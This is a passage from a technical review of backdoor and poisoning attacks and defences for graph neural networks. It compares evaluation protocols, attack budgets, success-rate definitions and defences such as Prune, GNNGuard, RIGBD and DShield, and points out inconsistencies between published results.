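4. Poison 10 nodes on Cora, 40 on PubMed, 80 on Flickr or 160 on OGB-arXiv. Each trigger has at most three nodes, and the target class is always class 0.
5. Train GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT victims five times each, and report attack success and clean accuracy.

The inductive split is a strength because the attacker can't design the triggers around the test nodes. Testing three architectures also shows whether a backdoor transfers, but averaging over them can hide a failure on one. GTA's average of 90.25% on Cora combines 98.9% against a GCN, 99.5% against GraphSAGE, and 72.3% against GAT, where the standard deviation was 27.7 points.

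The paper uses only class 0 as the target class, so it doesn't show whether other classes are easier or harder to target. It also doesn't report success by the target node's degree, although a trigger attached by one edge may have less effect on a well-connected node. Adding GAB's degree groups would test this with little extra work.

The number of triggers present at once also affects the results. According to *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025), earlier studies measured success inaccurately because triggers on different test nodes influenced one another. Attaching one trigger at a time, or keeping the targets' neighbourhoods separate, avoids this interference.

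Later papers share parts of the protocol, but their results are not comparable. *DMGNN* (2024) uses the same four datasets and two measures. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) adds CiteSeer and a co-author graph, while *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) keeps the three victim architectures but tests node classification on Cora, CiteSeer and Flickr. The DPGBA experiments poisoned more than three times as many nodes on OGB-arXiv. A newcomer should rerun the older attacks rather than copy their published rates.

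The usual set of attacks is also narrow. Many defence papers test SBA, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA, which all attach subgraphs as triggers. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) keeps the inductive setting but argues that defences built for subgraph triggers don't generalise to feature triggers. A fair test of a general defence needs at least one feature trigger, such as CGBA's.

For graph classification, *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025) uses four graph datasets and tests SBA, GTA and Motif-Backdoor, but not UGBA or DPGBA. Its results don't show which defence works best for node classification.

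A common benchmark wouldn't solve every problem. BackdoorBench provides one for backdoor research more broadly, but *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, criticises it for covering only 12 defences and few threat models. The review also finds that many researchers rely on outdated attacks and easy datasets.

### Why budgets don't share a scale

An attack's budget may be a number of edges per target, a percentage of all edges, a number of poisoned nodes or a trigger size. These units count different things, so converting one into another always leaves something out. OGB-arXiv, with its 1,166,243 edges, gives a worked example:

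| Stated budget | Training edges changed | Nodes added in training | False labels | Changes at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five edges for one target | 5 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 5% of all edges | 58,312 | 0 | 0 | None |
| UGBA: 160 poisoned nodes, three trigger nodes each | 160 to 640 | 480 | 160 | Three nodes and up to four edges per target |

UGBA attaches each trigger to a poisoned node with one edge, and the three trigger nodes can have at most three edges among themselves. Poisoning a node therefore adds one to four edges, for a total of at most 640. This is 0.05% of the graph's edges, about 91 times less than a 5% budget.

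But this figure excludes the 160 false labels, the 480 new nodes, each with 128 features that the attacker chooses, and the triggers attached after training. Dai and colleagues' split has about 16,934 target nodes on OGB-arXiv. Attaching a trigger to every one would add up to 67,736 edges, more than the 5% budget. UGBA seems to need far fewer changes than an untargeted attack if only training changes count, but it may need more if all changes count.

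The same number of edges can also be a large or small change depending on where they go. Five edges are only 0.1% of Cora's edges, but they more than triple the neighbourhood of a target with two neighbours, while adding 5% to that of a target with 100. An attacker who poisoned one graph against 50 targets at once, using five edges for each, would add 250 edges, or 4.9% of Cora's total. GAB restores the graph between targets, so its results don't show how such a combined attack would perform.

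Percentages of poisoned examples also need a stated denominator. Bkd-FedGNN's default rate of 10% applies to one client's data, which is 2% of all the data if five clients hold equal amounts.

Benchmarks should rank attacks only against others with the same kind of access and plot success over a range of budgets. They should also report a full row of counts, like those in the table, for every result. Readers can then judge which changes would be hardest to make in a particular system. On a site with open registration, for example, 480 fake accounts may be easier to obtain than 160 false labels.

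## Measuring attack success and stealth

Even with a fair set-up, evaluators have to decide what counts as a success and which nodes to count. They use the misclassification rate for attacks that aim to cause any error, and the attack success rate (ASR) for backdoors. With either metric, they also need to report the model's accuracy on clean data.

### The formulas

Let $T$ be the set of attacked test nodes, $f$ the model trained on the poisoned graph and $f_0$ a model trained in the same way on the clean graph. As before, $y_v$ is a node's true class, $g_v$ its trigger and $y_t$ the target class. The three measures are

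$$\text{misclassification rate} = \frac{\#\{v \in T : f(v) \neq y_v\}}{|T|}$$

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{v \in T : f(v + g_v) = y_t\}}{|T|}$$

$$\text{clean-accuracy drop} = \text{Acc}(f_0) - \text{Acc}(f)$$

where # counts nodes and Acc is accuracy on nodes without triggers.

Ngo and colleagues put only correctly classified nodes in $T$, so that mistakes the model already made don't count for the attacker. Suppose a model is 85% accurate and an attack flips 30% of the nodes it gets right. The misclassification rate is 30% by this definition, but it would be about 40% over all nodes, because most of the 15% that were already wrong stay wrong.

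Papers use different names for accuracy. Dai and colleagues use "clean accuracy" for the backdoored model's accuracy on clean nodes. Dai and Xiong use "clean accuracy" for the clean model's accuracy and "benign accuracy" for the backdoored model's. Zhang and colleagues call the latter "backdoor accuracy" in the SBA experiments.

If the victim uses a defence, the clean baseline $f_0$ has to use it too. On OGB-arXiv, Dai and colleagues measured 65.50% accuracy for a clean model, 62.16% for a clean model with edge pruning, and 62.58% for a pruned model poisoned by UGBA. The correct baseline is the pruned clean model, and the poisoned model's accuracy is 0.4 points higher. Using the unpruned clean model as the baseline would instead show a drop of 2.9 points, all of it due to pruning.

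### Whether target-class nodes count

A triggered node that already belongs to the target class can count as a success even if the trigger does nothing. *DShield* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which presents a defence that filters out suspicious training nodes, defines attack success rate (ASR) over nodes from other classes only. Dai and colleagues define it over all attacked nodes and mention no exclusion.

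Suppose a graph has three classes and 100 triggered test nodes, with 40 in class A (the target class), 35 in B and 25 in C.

| Situation | A nodes assigned to A | B and C nodes assigned to A | ASR, all nodes | ASR, without A nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless trigger, perfect model | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 40% | 0% |
| Useless trigger, ordinary model | 36 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 42% | 10% |
| Moderate backdoor | 38 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 68% | 50% |
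| Strong backdoor | 40 of 40 | 57 of 60 | 97% | 95% |
| Model that avoids A when it meets the trigger | 1 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 1% | 0% |

The two definitions nearly agree about the strong backdoor and differ by 32 points or more about the useless one. The choice therefore matters most for weak attacks, and for strong attacks that a defence has weakened. In general,

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = \pi s + (1-\pi)\,\text{ASR}_{\text{others}}$$

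where $\pi$ is the target class's share of the triggered nodes and $s$ is the fraction of those that the model still assigns to it. If the attacker had picked class C, a useless trigger against a perfect model would have scored 25% instead of 40%.

### The no-poison floor

The comparison with a clean model, which Zhang and colleagues made for SBA, gives a floor: the success rate of the same triggers without any poisoning. Yu and colleagues report it for five attacks on node classifiers. Three of these combine two existing attacks, and the other two, AdaDA and AdaCA, are versions of UGBA and of the clean-label attack GCBA that they redesigned to evade DShield. On PubMed, with a GCN, the success rates were:

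| Attack | Poisoned, no defence | Not poisoned (floor) | Poisoned, with DShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGBA + LGCB | 88.73% | 37.92% | 0.15% |
| UGBA + GCBA | 91.89% | 39.61% | 2.92% |
| GCBA + PerCBA | 89.01% | 39.52% | 13.39% |
| AdaDA | 88.72% | 40.23% | 32.61% |
| AdaCA | 87.88% | 3.82% | 5.68% |

The floor was between 7.75% and 9.47% on Cora and below 5% on Flickr and OGB-arXiv.

The clean model assigned about 40% of triggered PubMed nodes to the target class. If that rate excludes target-class nodes, ordinary classification errors can't account for it. The clean models in the first four tests were 82% to 84% accurate, so even if every error had gone to the target class, the errors would cover less than 30% of the nodes outside it.

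One possible explanation is that the evaluation code counted target-class nodes after all, in which case a useless trigger would score about the target class's share of nodes. *GraphSR* (2023), a paper on unbalanced classes, reports that PubMed's three classes hold 20.8%, 39.9% and 39.3% of its nodes. Yu and colleagues target the second label, whose share matches the floor of 38% to 40%. One of Cora's seven classes holds 8.0% of its nodes, which also fits. Dai and colleagues target class 0, and in their experiments the attacks that failed on PubMed mostly scored between 21% and 23%, close to the share of the smallest class.

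The other explanation is evasion, in which a trigger optimised against a surrogate also misleads a clean model. There is good evidence that this can happen. AGIA, which adds nodes only at test time, succeeded 77% of the time on Flickr against a GCN with edge pruning. In image classification, *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) compared optimised triggers on clean and poisoned versions of one classifier. The triggers succeeded 41% to 76% of the time on the clean version and 82% to 97% when 1% of the training data was poisoned. The highest rate on the clean version came when the surrogate had the same architecture as the classifier.

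*Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a 2020 survey, distinguishes backdoor attacks from evasion attacks: a backdoor trigger works on any input and any poisoned model, whereas an evasion attack is usually tailored to one input. The distinction is less clear for GTA and UGBA, which generate a new trigger for every node.

For PubMed, class frequency is the more likely explanation. Four attacks with quite different triggers are unlikely to mislead a clean model at almost the same rate, and that rate is unlikely to match the size of the class by accident. But this explanation contradicts the definition that Yu and colleagues give, and it doesn't explain AdaCA, whose 3.82% looks like a rate that excludes target-class nodes. Checking the released code should settle the question.

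Some published results look weaker when compared with the floor. In Zhang and colleagues' BA-Logic experiments, ERBA scored 22.2% to 23.0% on PubMed however many nodes it poisoned, and in Dai and colleagues' tests, GBAST scored 21.3% once the victim pruned edges and discarded labels. Both attacks had probably failed completely. TRAP, which builds transferable triggers, scored 48.34% on PubMed without a defence in Yu and colleagues' tests. If that figure includes target-class nodes and all of them kept their class, TRAP moved only 14% of the other nodes into the target class.

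### What a rate below the floor means

DShield scores 0.15% against UGBA + LGCB, far below the floor of 37.92%. A model that ignored the trigger would score at the floor, provided the floor itself doesn't come from evasion, so ignoring the trigger can't alone explain DShield's score.

If the rate counts target-class nodes, a score near zero means that almost every triggered node from the target class now gets a wrong label, as in the last row of the three-class example. The trigger still controls the prediction, but it now pushes nodes away from the target class. If the rate excludes those nodes and the floor comes from evasion, a score near zero is a better result, because the defence has removed both the backdoor and the trigger's effect on clean models.

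DShield's training loss makes the first reading plausible. After DShield flags suspicious nodes, it penalizes the new model for giving them the target label. Yu and colleagues included this penalty to stop triggers that would fool a clean model, but it could also train the model to avoid the target class when the input contains something like the trigger.

Accuracy on triggered nodes would show whether a defence has neutralised a trigger. If it has, the model should classify triggered nodes about as accurately as clean ones, in every class including the target. Yu and colleagues don't report this accuracy, so an ASR of 0.15% shows that the original attack failed but not that triggered nodes are safe.

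### The same attacks in two papers

Yu and colleagues took their data split and numbers of poisoned nodes from Dai and colleagues. Both papers use three-node triggers for SBA, GTA and UGBA, and a two-layer GCN as the surrogate. When the victim model is also a GCN, the two papers should report similar success rates, but only some of the rates are similar.

| Attack | Graph | Defence | Dai and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
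|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGBA | Cora | None | 98.8% | 97.51% |
| UGBA | Cora | Pruning | 99.6% | 54.47% |
| UGBA | PubMed | Pruning | 93.0% | 66.85% |
| UGBA | OGB-arXiv | Pruning | 94.0% | 99.39% |
| GTA | Cora | Pruning | 17.7% | 16.42% |
| GTA | Flickr | Pruning | 0% | 91.89% |
| SBA | Flickr | None | 0% | 98.91% |
| SBA | OGB-arXiv | None | 0.3% or 1.8% | 84.80% |

(Dai and colleagues ran two versions of SBA, hence the two figures for OGB-arXiv. Both versions scored 0% on Flickr.)

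Random variation can't explain gaps of 45 to 99 points when the standard deviations are mostly below three. The papers differ in at least these settings:

| Setting | Dai and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target class | Class 0 | Label 2 (class 1 in the code's numbering) |
| Labelled nodes | 10% | 10% in the description, but the listed counts come to 20% on Cora, PubMed and Flickr and 17% on OGB-arXiv |
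| Runs per architecture | 5 | 3 |
| Choice of poisoned nodes for SBA and GTA | Random | By cluster and degree, as in UGBA |
| Version of SBA | Two, named | Not stated |
| Pruning threshold | Set to cut about 10% of edges | Not stated |

Neither paper establishes which of these caused the gaps. The choice of target class plausibly explains the gap for SBA on Flickr, where a clean GCN is only about 46% accurate and may almost never predict some classes. The victim's architecture matters too. Yu and colleagues measured 0.10% for SBA against GAT on Flickr, close to the 0% that Dai and colleagues found.

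After pruning, the success rates of UGBA and two attacks with single-node triggers all fell to between 54% and 57% on Cora, and to between 67% and 70% on PubMed. If those rates count target-class nodes, pruning stopped roughly half of the triggers from each attack on both graphs. This suggests that the drop had more to do with how Yu and colleagues applied the pruning than with any weakness in UGBA. An example command released with DShield also appears to set UGBA's similarity threshold to 1.0 on Cora, where Dai and colleagues used 0.5. A stricter threshold should help triggers survive pruning, which makes the lower rate harder to explain.

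DPGBA shows a similar gap. It scored 19.93% on Flickr in Yu and colleagues' tests, while the paper that introduced it reported an average of 96.4% using twice as many poisoned nodes.

These differences also affect claims about defences. Yu and colleagues highlight that DShield cut UGBA's success on Cora to 1.33%, compared with 54.47% for pruning, the next best defence. Using Dai and colleagues' figure of 99.6% instead would mean that pruning provides no defence. Before relying on either figure, it would help to rerun UGBA and SBA with both target classes and a stated pruning threshold, changing one setting at a time.

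### How precise the rates are

Ngo and colleagues base most of their misclassification rates on 750 attacked nodes. If these were 750 independent draws with the same chance $p$ of success, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{750}}$$

Nettack's rate of 33.47% against a retrained GCN on Cora has a standard error of 1.7 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±3.4 points. Two such attacks would have to differ by more than about 4.8 points for the difference to exceed sampling error. PR-BCD's rate of 32.80% is lower by five nodes out of 750, so the two attacks are tied.

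But the 750 outcomes aren't independent. The targets in one run share a set of weights, and the three runs on a split share its training labels. Each test set also holds 80% of the graph, so the best-connected nodes are targeted repeatedly.

The choice of targets instead reduces the spread between runs. If each run were 50 independent draws, Nettack's rate would have a standard deviation of 6.7 points between runs. The reported figure is about 4, probably because every run has the same mix of easy and hard targets.

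A more cautious method is to average the three runs on each split and compute the interval from the five averages. If those averages had a standard deviation of 4 points, the 95% interval would be about ±5 points, because five values give only a rough estimate of the spread. Comparing two attacks on the same splits and targets is more sensitive, since the difficulty of each split then cancels out.

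The units of published error figures also need checking. Ngo and colleagues report Nettack's result as 33.47 ± 0.04, where the rate is a percentage but the error seems to be a fraction, equal to 4 percentage points. If so, reading the error as 0.04 percentage points would understate it a hundredfold. In the same table, GNNGuard's result is 7.47 ± 5.37, with both numbers in percentage points.

Some of Yu and colleagues' standard deviations also look wrong. For GAT on OGB-arXiv, 11 of the 14 attack success rates without a defence or with pruning have a standard deviation of exactly 0.71 or 1.41. Two runs that differed by one or two percentage points would give these values, but the paper reports three runs. These standard deviations shouldn't be used in significance tests.

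An average over architectures can also hide an unstable attack. GTA's success rate against GAT on Flickr was 66.2%, with a standard deviation of 34.9 points. Since the rate cannot exceed 100%, a spread that large suggests that the attack worked almost perfectly in some runs and badly in others. UGBA's rate against GAT on Flickr under pruning also varied widely, at 72.2% ± 27.5, yet the published averages were 88.64% for GTA and 90.34% for UGBA.

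### What the stealth measures miss

Papers judge whether an owner would notice a backdoor mainly by clean accuracy, but it hardly differs between attacks. In one set of tests by Liu and Li, five attacks had success rates from 48% to 97%, while clean accuracy stayed between 80% and 82%. Test sets can also be too small to show a drop. Dai and colleagues' split leaves about 270 clean test nodes on Cora, so one percentage point is fewer than three nodes.

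Overall accuracy also doesn't show which classes the model wrongly predicts. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier findings that poisoned networks tend to misclassify inputs as the target class. Suppose a model makes 150 errors on 1,000 clean nodes both before and after poisoning, but the number of nodes wrongly assigned to the target class rises from 50 to 120. Accuracy stays at 85%, but a table of true classes against predicted classes would show the change.

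Edge similarity shows whether a trigger's edges join nodes with similar features. Dai and colleagues plotted the cosine similarity of trigger edges and clean edges on OGB-arXiv. GTA's trigger edges had low values, while UGBA's were in the same range as the clean edges. What counts as low depends on the graph. To remove the least similar edges, about 10% of the total, Dai and colleagues needed a threshold of about 0.1 on Cora, 0.2 on PubMed, 0.4 on Flickr and 0.8 on OGB-arXiv.

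Cosine similarity also ignores the magnitude of the features, which outlier detection used to catch UGBA. A simpler check might have worked on Cora, whose features are all 0 or 1. UGBA's generator rounds its edges to 0 or 1 but not its features, so an owner could find the trigger nodes by looking for any other value. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* restricts triggers by feature range and type as well as similarity. Every stealth comparison should include such checks because they need no trained detector, though they can't catch a trigger that combines plausible values in an unusual way.

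Degree tests, such as the one in Nettack, are almost useless for detecting small backdoors in large graphs. For example, UGBA's 480 trigger nodes barely change the degree distribution of the well over 100,000 training nodes in OGB-arXiv. The tests also ignore node features.

Outlier detectors score each node individually, so they can find a few odd ones in a large graph. But the result depends on the detector, and an attacker can train triggers to evade a particular one, as DPGBA does. Removing outliers can also delete many real nodes. The worst-scoring 3% of the OGB-arXiv training graph is about 4,100 nodes, of which at most 480 could come from UGBA. A removal test that reports only the fall in ASR omits this loss. Detectors that use only features and edges also miss false labels on otherwise normal nodes.

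Passing one of these tests is therefore evidence of stealth against that test only, and weak evidence if the attacker optimised for it. A detector that was not used to design the attack gives a much better indication of stealth.

### The minimum to report

For a backdoor attack or a defence against one, a reader needs at least these figures, separately for each graph and victim architecture:

- The target class, its share of the test nodes, and the ASR over nodes from other classes, with the number of nodes behind it.
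- The share of those nodes that the model assigns to the target class in four cases: clean or poisoned training, with and without the trigger at test time.
- Accuracy on triggered nodes, by true class.
- Accuracy on clean nodes for the clean and the poisoned model, both with the same defence, and the share of errors that go to the target class.
- The number of splits and runs, the result of each run, and an interval computed across splits.
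- The number of triggers attached at once, since they can interfere with one another.
- The result of at least one stealth test that the attack wasn't trained to pass, with its false-alarm rate.

For attacks that aim to cause any error, the misclassification rate replaces the first three measures. It should be reported with the model's clean accuracy, the rate for each group of targets, the rate under random changes with the same budget, and the rate after retraining on the unchanged graph.

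## Choosing and running the defences

An owner can clean the graph before training, use a network that gives suspicious neighbours less weight, or search a trained model for signs of poisoning and then train a new one. Most of these defences work well against the attacks they were designed to stop and much less well against others.

### Prune and outlier detection

Prune, which Dai and colleagues proposed together with UGBA, relies on homophily. The owner deletes the edges whose endpoints have the lowest cosine similarity and trains on the remaining graph. A stricter version also discards the labels of those endpoints, since an attacker may have falsified them. The owner can prune new data the same way before classifying it.

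Outlier detection, which came with DPGBA, instead removes the nodes that an autoencoder reconstructs worst.

Neither Prune nor outlier detection works against the attack that came after it. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested both on six graphs. Prune held GTA's success rate to 28.10% or less, but UGBA and DPGBA still succeeded at least 88% of the time. Outlier detection held GTA and UGBA to 2.12% or less, but DPGBA still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

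Discarding labels can also reduce the model's accuracy by more than half. Yu and colleagues tested a method called Isolate, which is probably Prune with label discarding. On Cora, it cut SBA's success rate from 53.14% to 4.06%, but clean accuracy fell from 84.07% to 37.19%.

### How pruning can help the attacker

Prune made some attacks stronger. EBA, a dirty-label attack, uses changes to a node's own features as its trigger, and so does the clean-label attack GCBA. Yu and colleagues measured these success rates with a GCN:

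| Graph | EBA, no defence | EBA, Prune | GCBA, no defence | GCBA, Prune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 71.81% | 100% | 81.74% | 99.70% |
| PubMed | 84.79% | 99.95% | 78.86% | 99.83% |
| Flickr | 56.89% | 100% | 60.48% | 78.50% |
| OGB-arXiv | 81.16% | 64.64% | 26.84% | 23.14% |

Their explanation is that such defences also remove normal nodes or edges, which increases the influence of the poisoned ones. The GCN formula shows how this could happen. It gives a node's own features a weight of $1/d_v$, which is 1/4 for a node with three neighbours. If an attacker rewrites those features, the node no longer resembles its neighbours, and Prune may cut the edges to them. If it cuts all three, the weight rises to 1 and the model classifies the node from the trigger alone. Counting the edges removed from triggered nodes would test this explanation.

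An evaluation of Prune that uses only subgraph triggers would miss this problem entirely.

### GNNGuard and RUNG

GNNGuard makes a similar judgement about edges inside the network, and repeats it at every layer:

1. Compare the representations of the two nodes on each edge, and give the edge a high weight if they are similar.
2. Drop edges with very low weights.
3. Blend the new weights with those of the previous layer, so that the graph doesn't change abruptly during training.
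4. Combine each node's neighbours using these weights.

In the earlier example, the attacker flipped a target with two red neighbours from red to blue by adding a false edge to a blue node. If GNNGuard gave that edge a weight of zero, the target's scores would return to 0.60 for red and 0.40 for blue.

RUNG starts from a different view of averaging. Averaging over neighbours amounts to making linked nodes as similar as possible, with a penalty of $y^2$ for two nodes that differ by $y$. The pull on each node is the slope of the penalty, $2y$, so the most dissimilar neighbour pulls hardest, which is what an attacker wants. RUNG replaces the square with the minimax concave penalty:

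$$\rho(y) = \begin{cases} y - \dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & \text{if } y < \gamma \\[4pt] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & \text{if } y \geq \gamma \end{cases}$$

The penalty's slope at distance $y$ is $1 - y/\gamma$ up to the threshold $\gamma$ and zero beyond it. With $\gamma = 2$, a neighbour at distance 0.5 pulls with strength 0.75, one at distance 1.5 with strength 0.25, and one at distance 2 or more not at all. ElasticGNN, an earlier defence, relies partly on the absolute difference, whose pull is the same at any distance, so a large number of false edges can still pull a node towards the wrong class.

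### Defended models in GAB

Ngo and colleagues ran their seven attacks against nine defended models. The table gives misclassification rates, averaged over the attacks, after retraining with one changed edge per target. The first row is the average for an undefended GCN, calculated from their individual results. GRAND trains a model to give consistent predictions when parts of the data are missing, GARNET rebuilds the graph from its main structural patterns, and RobustGCN represents each node as a probability distribution.

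| Model | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 29.45% | 29.87% | 30.30% | 41.56% | 43.81% |
| GNNGuard | 8.22% | 4.45% | 5.06% | 31.36% | 0.00% |
| RUNG | 18.81% | 18.95% | Did not finish | 13.63% | 12.32% |
| GARNET | 20.51% | 21.51% | 16.45% | 21.92% | 26.11% |
| GRAND | 20.78% | 23.54% | 20.55% | 9.52% | 4.81% |
| ElasticGNN | 25.67% | 27.27% | 21.18% | 25.14% | 22.89% |
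| RobustGCN | 30.15% | 27.19% | 31.19% | 33.71% | 31.58% |
| NoisyGNN | 26.07% | 29.46% | 15.98% | 61.77% | 49.80% |

On the three homophilous graphs, GNNGuard was clearly the best defence, with an average rate of 5.92%. Its advantage shrank with larger budgets. Averaged over tests before and after retraining, its rate rose from 5.46% with one changed edge to 17.61% with five. RobustGCN was hardly better than no defence on these graphs.

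GNNGuard's results on the heterophilous graphs mean much less. The 0.00% on Chameleon comes from deleting every edge. On Squirrel, its average and standard deviation are identical before and after retraining, so one of the two results may be a copying error.

Before retraining, RUNG held the average attack success rate to 1.65% on Squirrel and 1.27% on Chameleon, both heterophilous graphs. After retraining, the averages rose to 13.63% and 12.32%, and GRAND did better on both graphs. Ngo and colleagues nevertheless name RUNG as the best defence on heterophilous graphs and write that it cuts the success rate of most attacks to about 2%, which is true only before retraining. The paper is also inconsistent about which defence comes second on homophilous graphs, with GRAND named in the main text and RUNG in an appendix. Its summary tables put the highest success rates in bold, as if ranking attacks,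 so the bold figures belong to the weakest defences.

NoisyGNN did worse than an undefended GCN on both heterophilous graphs. A defence can therefore make results worse under edge attacks as well as backdoor attacks, though other differences between the two models may explain part of the gap.

L1D-RND, the nearly random baseline, was the strongest attack in 18 of 45 defended poisoning settings, which covered three graphs, three defences and five budgets. The GRAND defence probably accounts for much of this, since L1D-RND was the strongest attack against it in 26 of 30 settings, counting tests before and after retraining. Against GCN-Jaccard, which deletes edges between nodes with few features in common, L1D-RND always ranked last.

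Ngo and colleagues suggest that existing defences are designed for carefully optimised changes and generalise badly to simple ones. Another likely reason is that the optimised attacks were computed on an undefended surrogate, so they may use exactly the edges that a defence removes. Either way, withstanding Nettack is weak evidence that a defence works if random edges to well-connected nodes do more damage.

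### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives the model many copies of the graph, each with random parts removed, so that any trigger is missing from some of them. One common version classifies a node on each copy and takes a majority vote. This can produce a robustness certificate, but the backdoor tests here measure only how often attacks succeed.

If a trigger is attached by one edge and each copy of the graph drops half the edges, the trigger survives in about half the copies and the vote could go either way. The results of Zhang and colleagues fit this pattern, with smoothing leaving the attack success rates of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA between 40% and 58% on five of the six graphs. Dropping more edges would remove the trigger more often, but it would also remove more true neighbours.

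Yu and colleagues tested a defence that removes some nodes and hides features of the rest. On Cora, it cut SBA's attack success rate from 53.14% to 8.12%, but UGBA's only from 97.51% to 90.41%.

With the same version on Flickr, the GAT victim had almost certainly collapsed into giving every node the same class. Its clean accuracy was exactly 40.35% under all seven dirty-label attacks, with a standard deviation of zero. The attack success rate was 0.00% in every case, which looks like a complete defence, but a collapsed model scores 0% whenever its one class isn't the attacker's target.

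### RIGBD

Zhang and colleagues designed RIGBD around the observation that a poisoned node's prediction depends heavily on the edge to its trigger. Deleting that edge should change the prediction far more than deleting an ordinary one:

1. Train a model on the poisoned graph.
2. Delete each edge with probability $\beta$ and classify every node again. Repeat this $K$ times, restoring the graph each time. The main experiments used $\beta = 0.5$ and $K = 20$.
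3. Give each labelled node the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_i,\, p_i^k\right)$$

4. Rank the nodes by score. The label of the top node is the suspected target class.
5. Go down the list until two nodes in a row have other labels, and flag every node above that point.
6. Train a new model that gives flagged nodes a low probability for the target class and fits the other labels as usual.

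In step 3, $p_i$ contains the class probabilities for node $i$ on the full graph, and $p_i^k$ contains those after the $k$-th round of deletions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are. Suppose there are two classes, and a poisoned node moves from (0.95, 0.05) to (0.10, 0.90) when it loses its trigger. That adds 1.99 to its score. A move from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.85, 0.15) adds only 0.01 to a clean node's score. The trigger's edge is missing in about ten of the 20 rounds, so the final scores are roughly 20 and 0.2.

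This works only if predictions for clean nodes stay stable when neighbours are deleted. In an ordinary GCN, deleting neighbours gives more weight to the node's own features, which could change the predictions for clean nodes too. RIGBD therefore leaves out each node's edge to itself while computing the scores. A theorem in the paper shows that the expected output for a clean node then stays the same.

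Deleting edges one at a time would be simpler, but it fails if two edges join the trigger to the node, because the remaining edge keeps the backdoor active. Random deletion removes both edges in about five out of 20 rounds.

The selection rule always returns a target class and flags at least one node, even on a clean graph. It also assumes that there is only one target class.

In the original experiments, the GTA, UGBA and DPGBA attacks succeeded against RIGBD at most 0.34% of the time on each of six graphs. On OGB-arXiv, RIGBD found 85% to 96% of the poisoned nodes, and 90% to 96% of the nodes it flagged were poisoned.

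Most of the protection comes from the retraining in step 6. With two rounds and a deletion rate of 0.1, RIGBD found only 17.4% of the poisoned nodes, yet DPGBA's success rate was 1.86%. The success rate was about 80% when Zhang and colleagues instead deleted those nodes and trained as usual.

### DShield

Yu and colleagues built DShield to catch both dirty-label and clean-label attacks. To detect false labels, it compares two models trained on the same poisoned graph. One trains on the labels. The other is self-supervised and learns only from the features and edges, by matching its representations of altered copies of the graph and reconstructing the features. Training on false labels moves the representations of poisoned nodes closer to those of the target class's real members, while the self-supervised model leaves them far apart.

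For two nodes with the same label, DShield computes

$$\max\left(0,\ D_{\text{self-supervised}} - D_{\text{supervised}}\right)$$

where each $D$ is the squared distance between the nodes in that model. If a poisoned node and a real member of the class are 6 apart in the self-supervised model and 1 apart in the supervised one, the result is 36 − 1 = 35. Two real members at distances 2.5 and 2 give 6.25 − 4 = 2.25.

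Clean-label attacks create no such gap because poisoned nodes keep their true labels, so DShield also checks which features the supervised model relies on. When these attacks alter features, the model depends on the same few features for every poisoned node. DShield keeps the features that support each prediction, compresses them into a few dimensions with UMAP, and measures the distances between nodes again.

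The remaining steps combine these results:

1. Merge the two sets of distances, giving more weight to the one that varies more.
2. Cluster the nodes of each label, requiring the main cluster to hold just over half of them. Nodes outside it are suspects.
3. Score each label by how far its suspects lie from its normal nodes, and treat labels with unusually high scores as target classes. Suspects with other labels go back into the training set.
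4. Train a new model on the remaining nodes, with a penalty for giving the suspects their stated label.

(The printed rule in step 3 selects labels whose scores are *within* the threshold. The surrounding text makes clear that it should select those beyond it.)

The table shows success rates without a defence and with DShield, for a GCN. GB-FGSM is a version of the neighbouring backdoor.

| Attack | Labels | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arXiv |
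|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | False | 53.14% → 1.33% | 62.84% → 35.91% | 98.91% → 0.00% | 84.80% → 0.00% |
| GTA | False | 96.22% → 0.74% | 96.54% → 0.73% | 95.24% → 0.47% | 52.11% → 0.92% |
| UGBA | False | 97.51% → 1.33% | 93.27% → 2.24% | 94.77% → 3.49% | 99.35% → 0.00% |
| GB-FGSM | False | 97.34% → 2.51% | 99.67% → 0.66% | 100% → 0.00% | 82.91% → 35.72% |
| TRAP | False | 19.86% → 13.38% | 48.34% → 45.77% | 19.42% → 5.56% | 6.90% → 0.39% |
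| GCBA | True | 81.74% → 1.11% | 78.86% → 1.91% | 60.48% → 1.66% | 26.84% → 0.00% |
| PerCBA | True | 84.87% → 3.41% | 100% → 8.09% | 7.05% → 0.04% | 18.06% → 0.00% |

The high rates for SBA and TRAP on PubMed may not be failures, because they are close to what a clean model seems to score there. GB-FGSM on OGB-arXiv is a clearer failure.

PerCBA was weak on the two larger graphs even without a defence, so those results are little evidence of how well DShield works. The tests on a GAT are more informative. Without a defence, PerCBA succeeded 99.13% of the time on Flickr and 92.79% on OGB-arXiv, and DShield reduced this to at most 0.01% on both. Both clean-label attacks in these tests alter a node's features, but BA-Logic attaches new nodes, and it is not known how well DShield works against it.

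The two halves of DShield do different jobs. On Cora, without the feature reconstruction in the self-supervised model, UGBA's success rate rose to 63.84% while GCBA's stayed at 0.25%. Without UMAP, GCBA's rose to 74.54% while UGBA's stayed at 0.12%. (Another ablation for UGBA on Cora has exactly the same figures as the one without reconstruction, standard deviations included, so one of them may be a copy.)

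### PRAETORIAN

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (May 2026) starts from the premise that any successful trigger must influence the target enough to outweigh its true neighbours, either through many trigger nodes working together or through a few very influential ones. Its defence, PRAETORIAN, has a score for each case.

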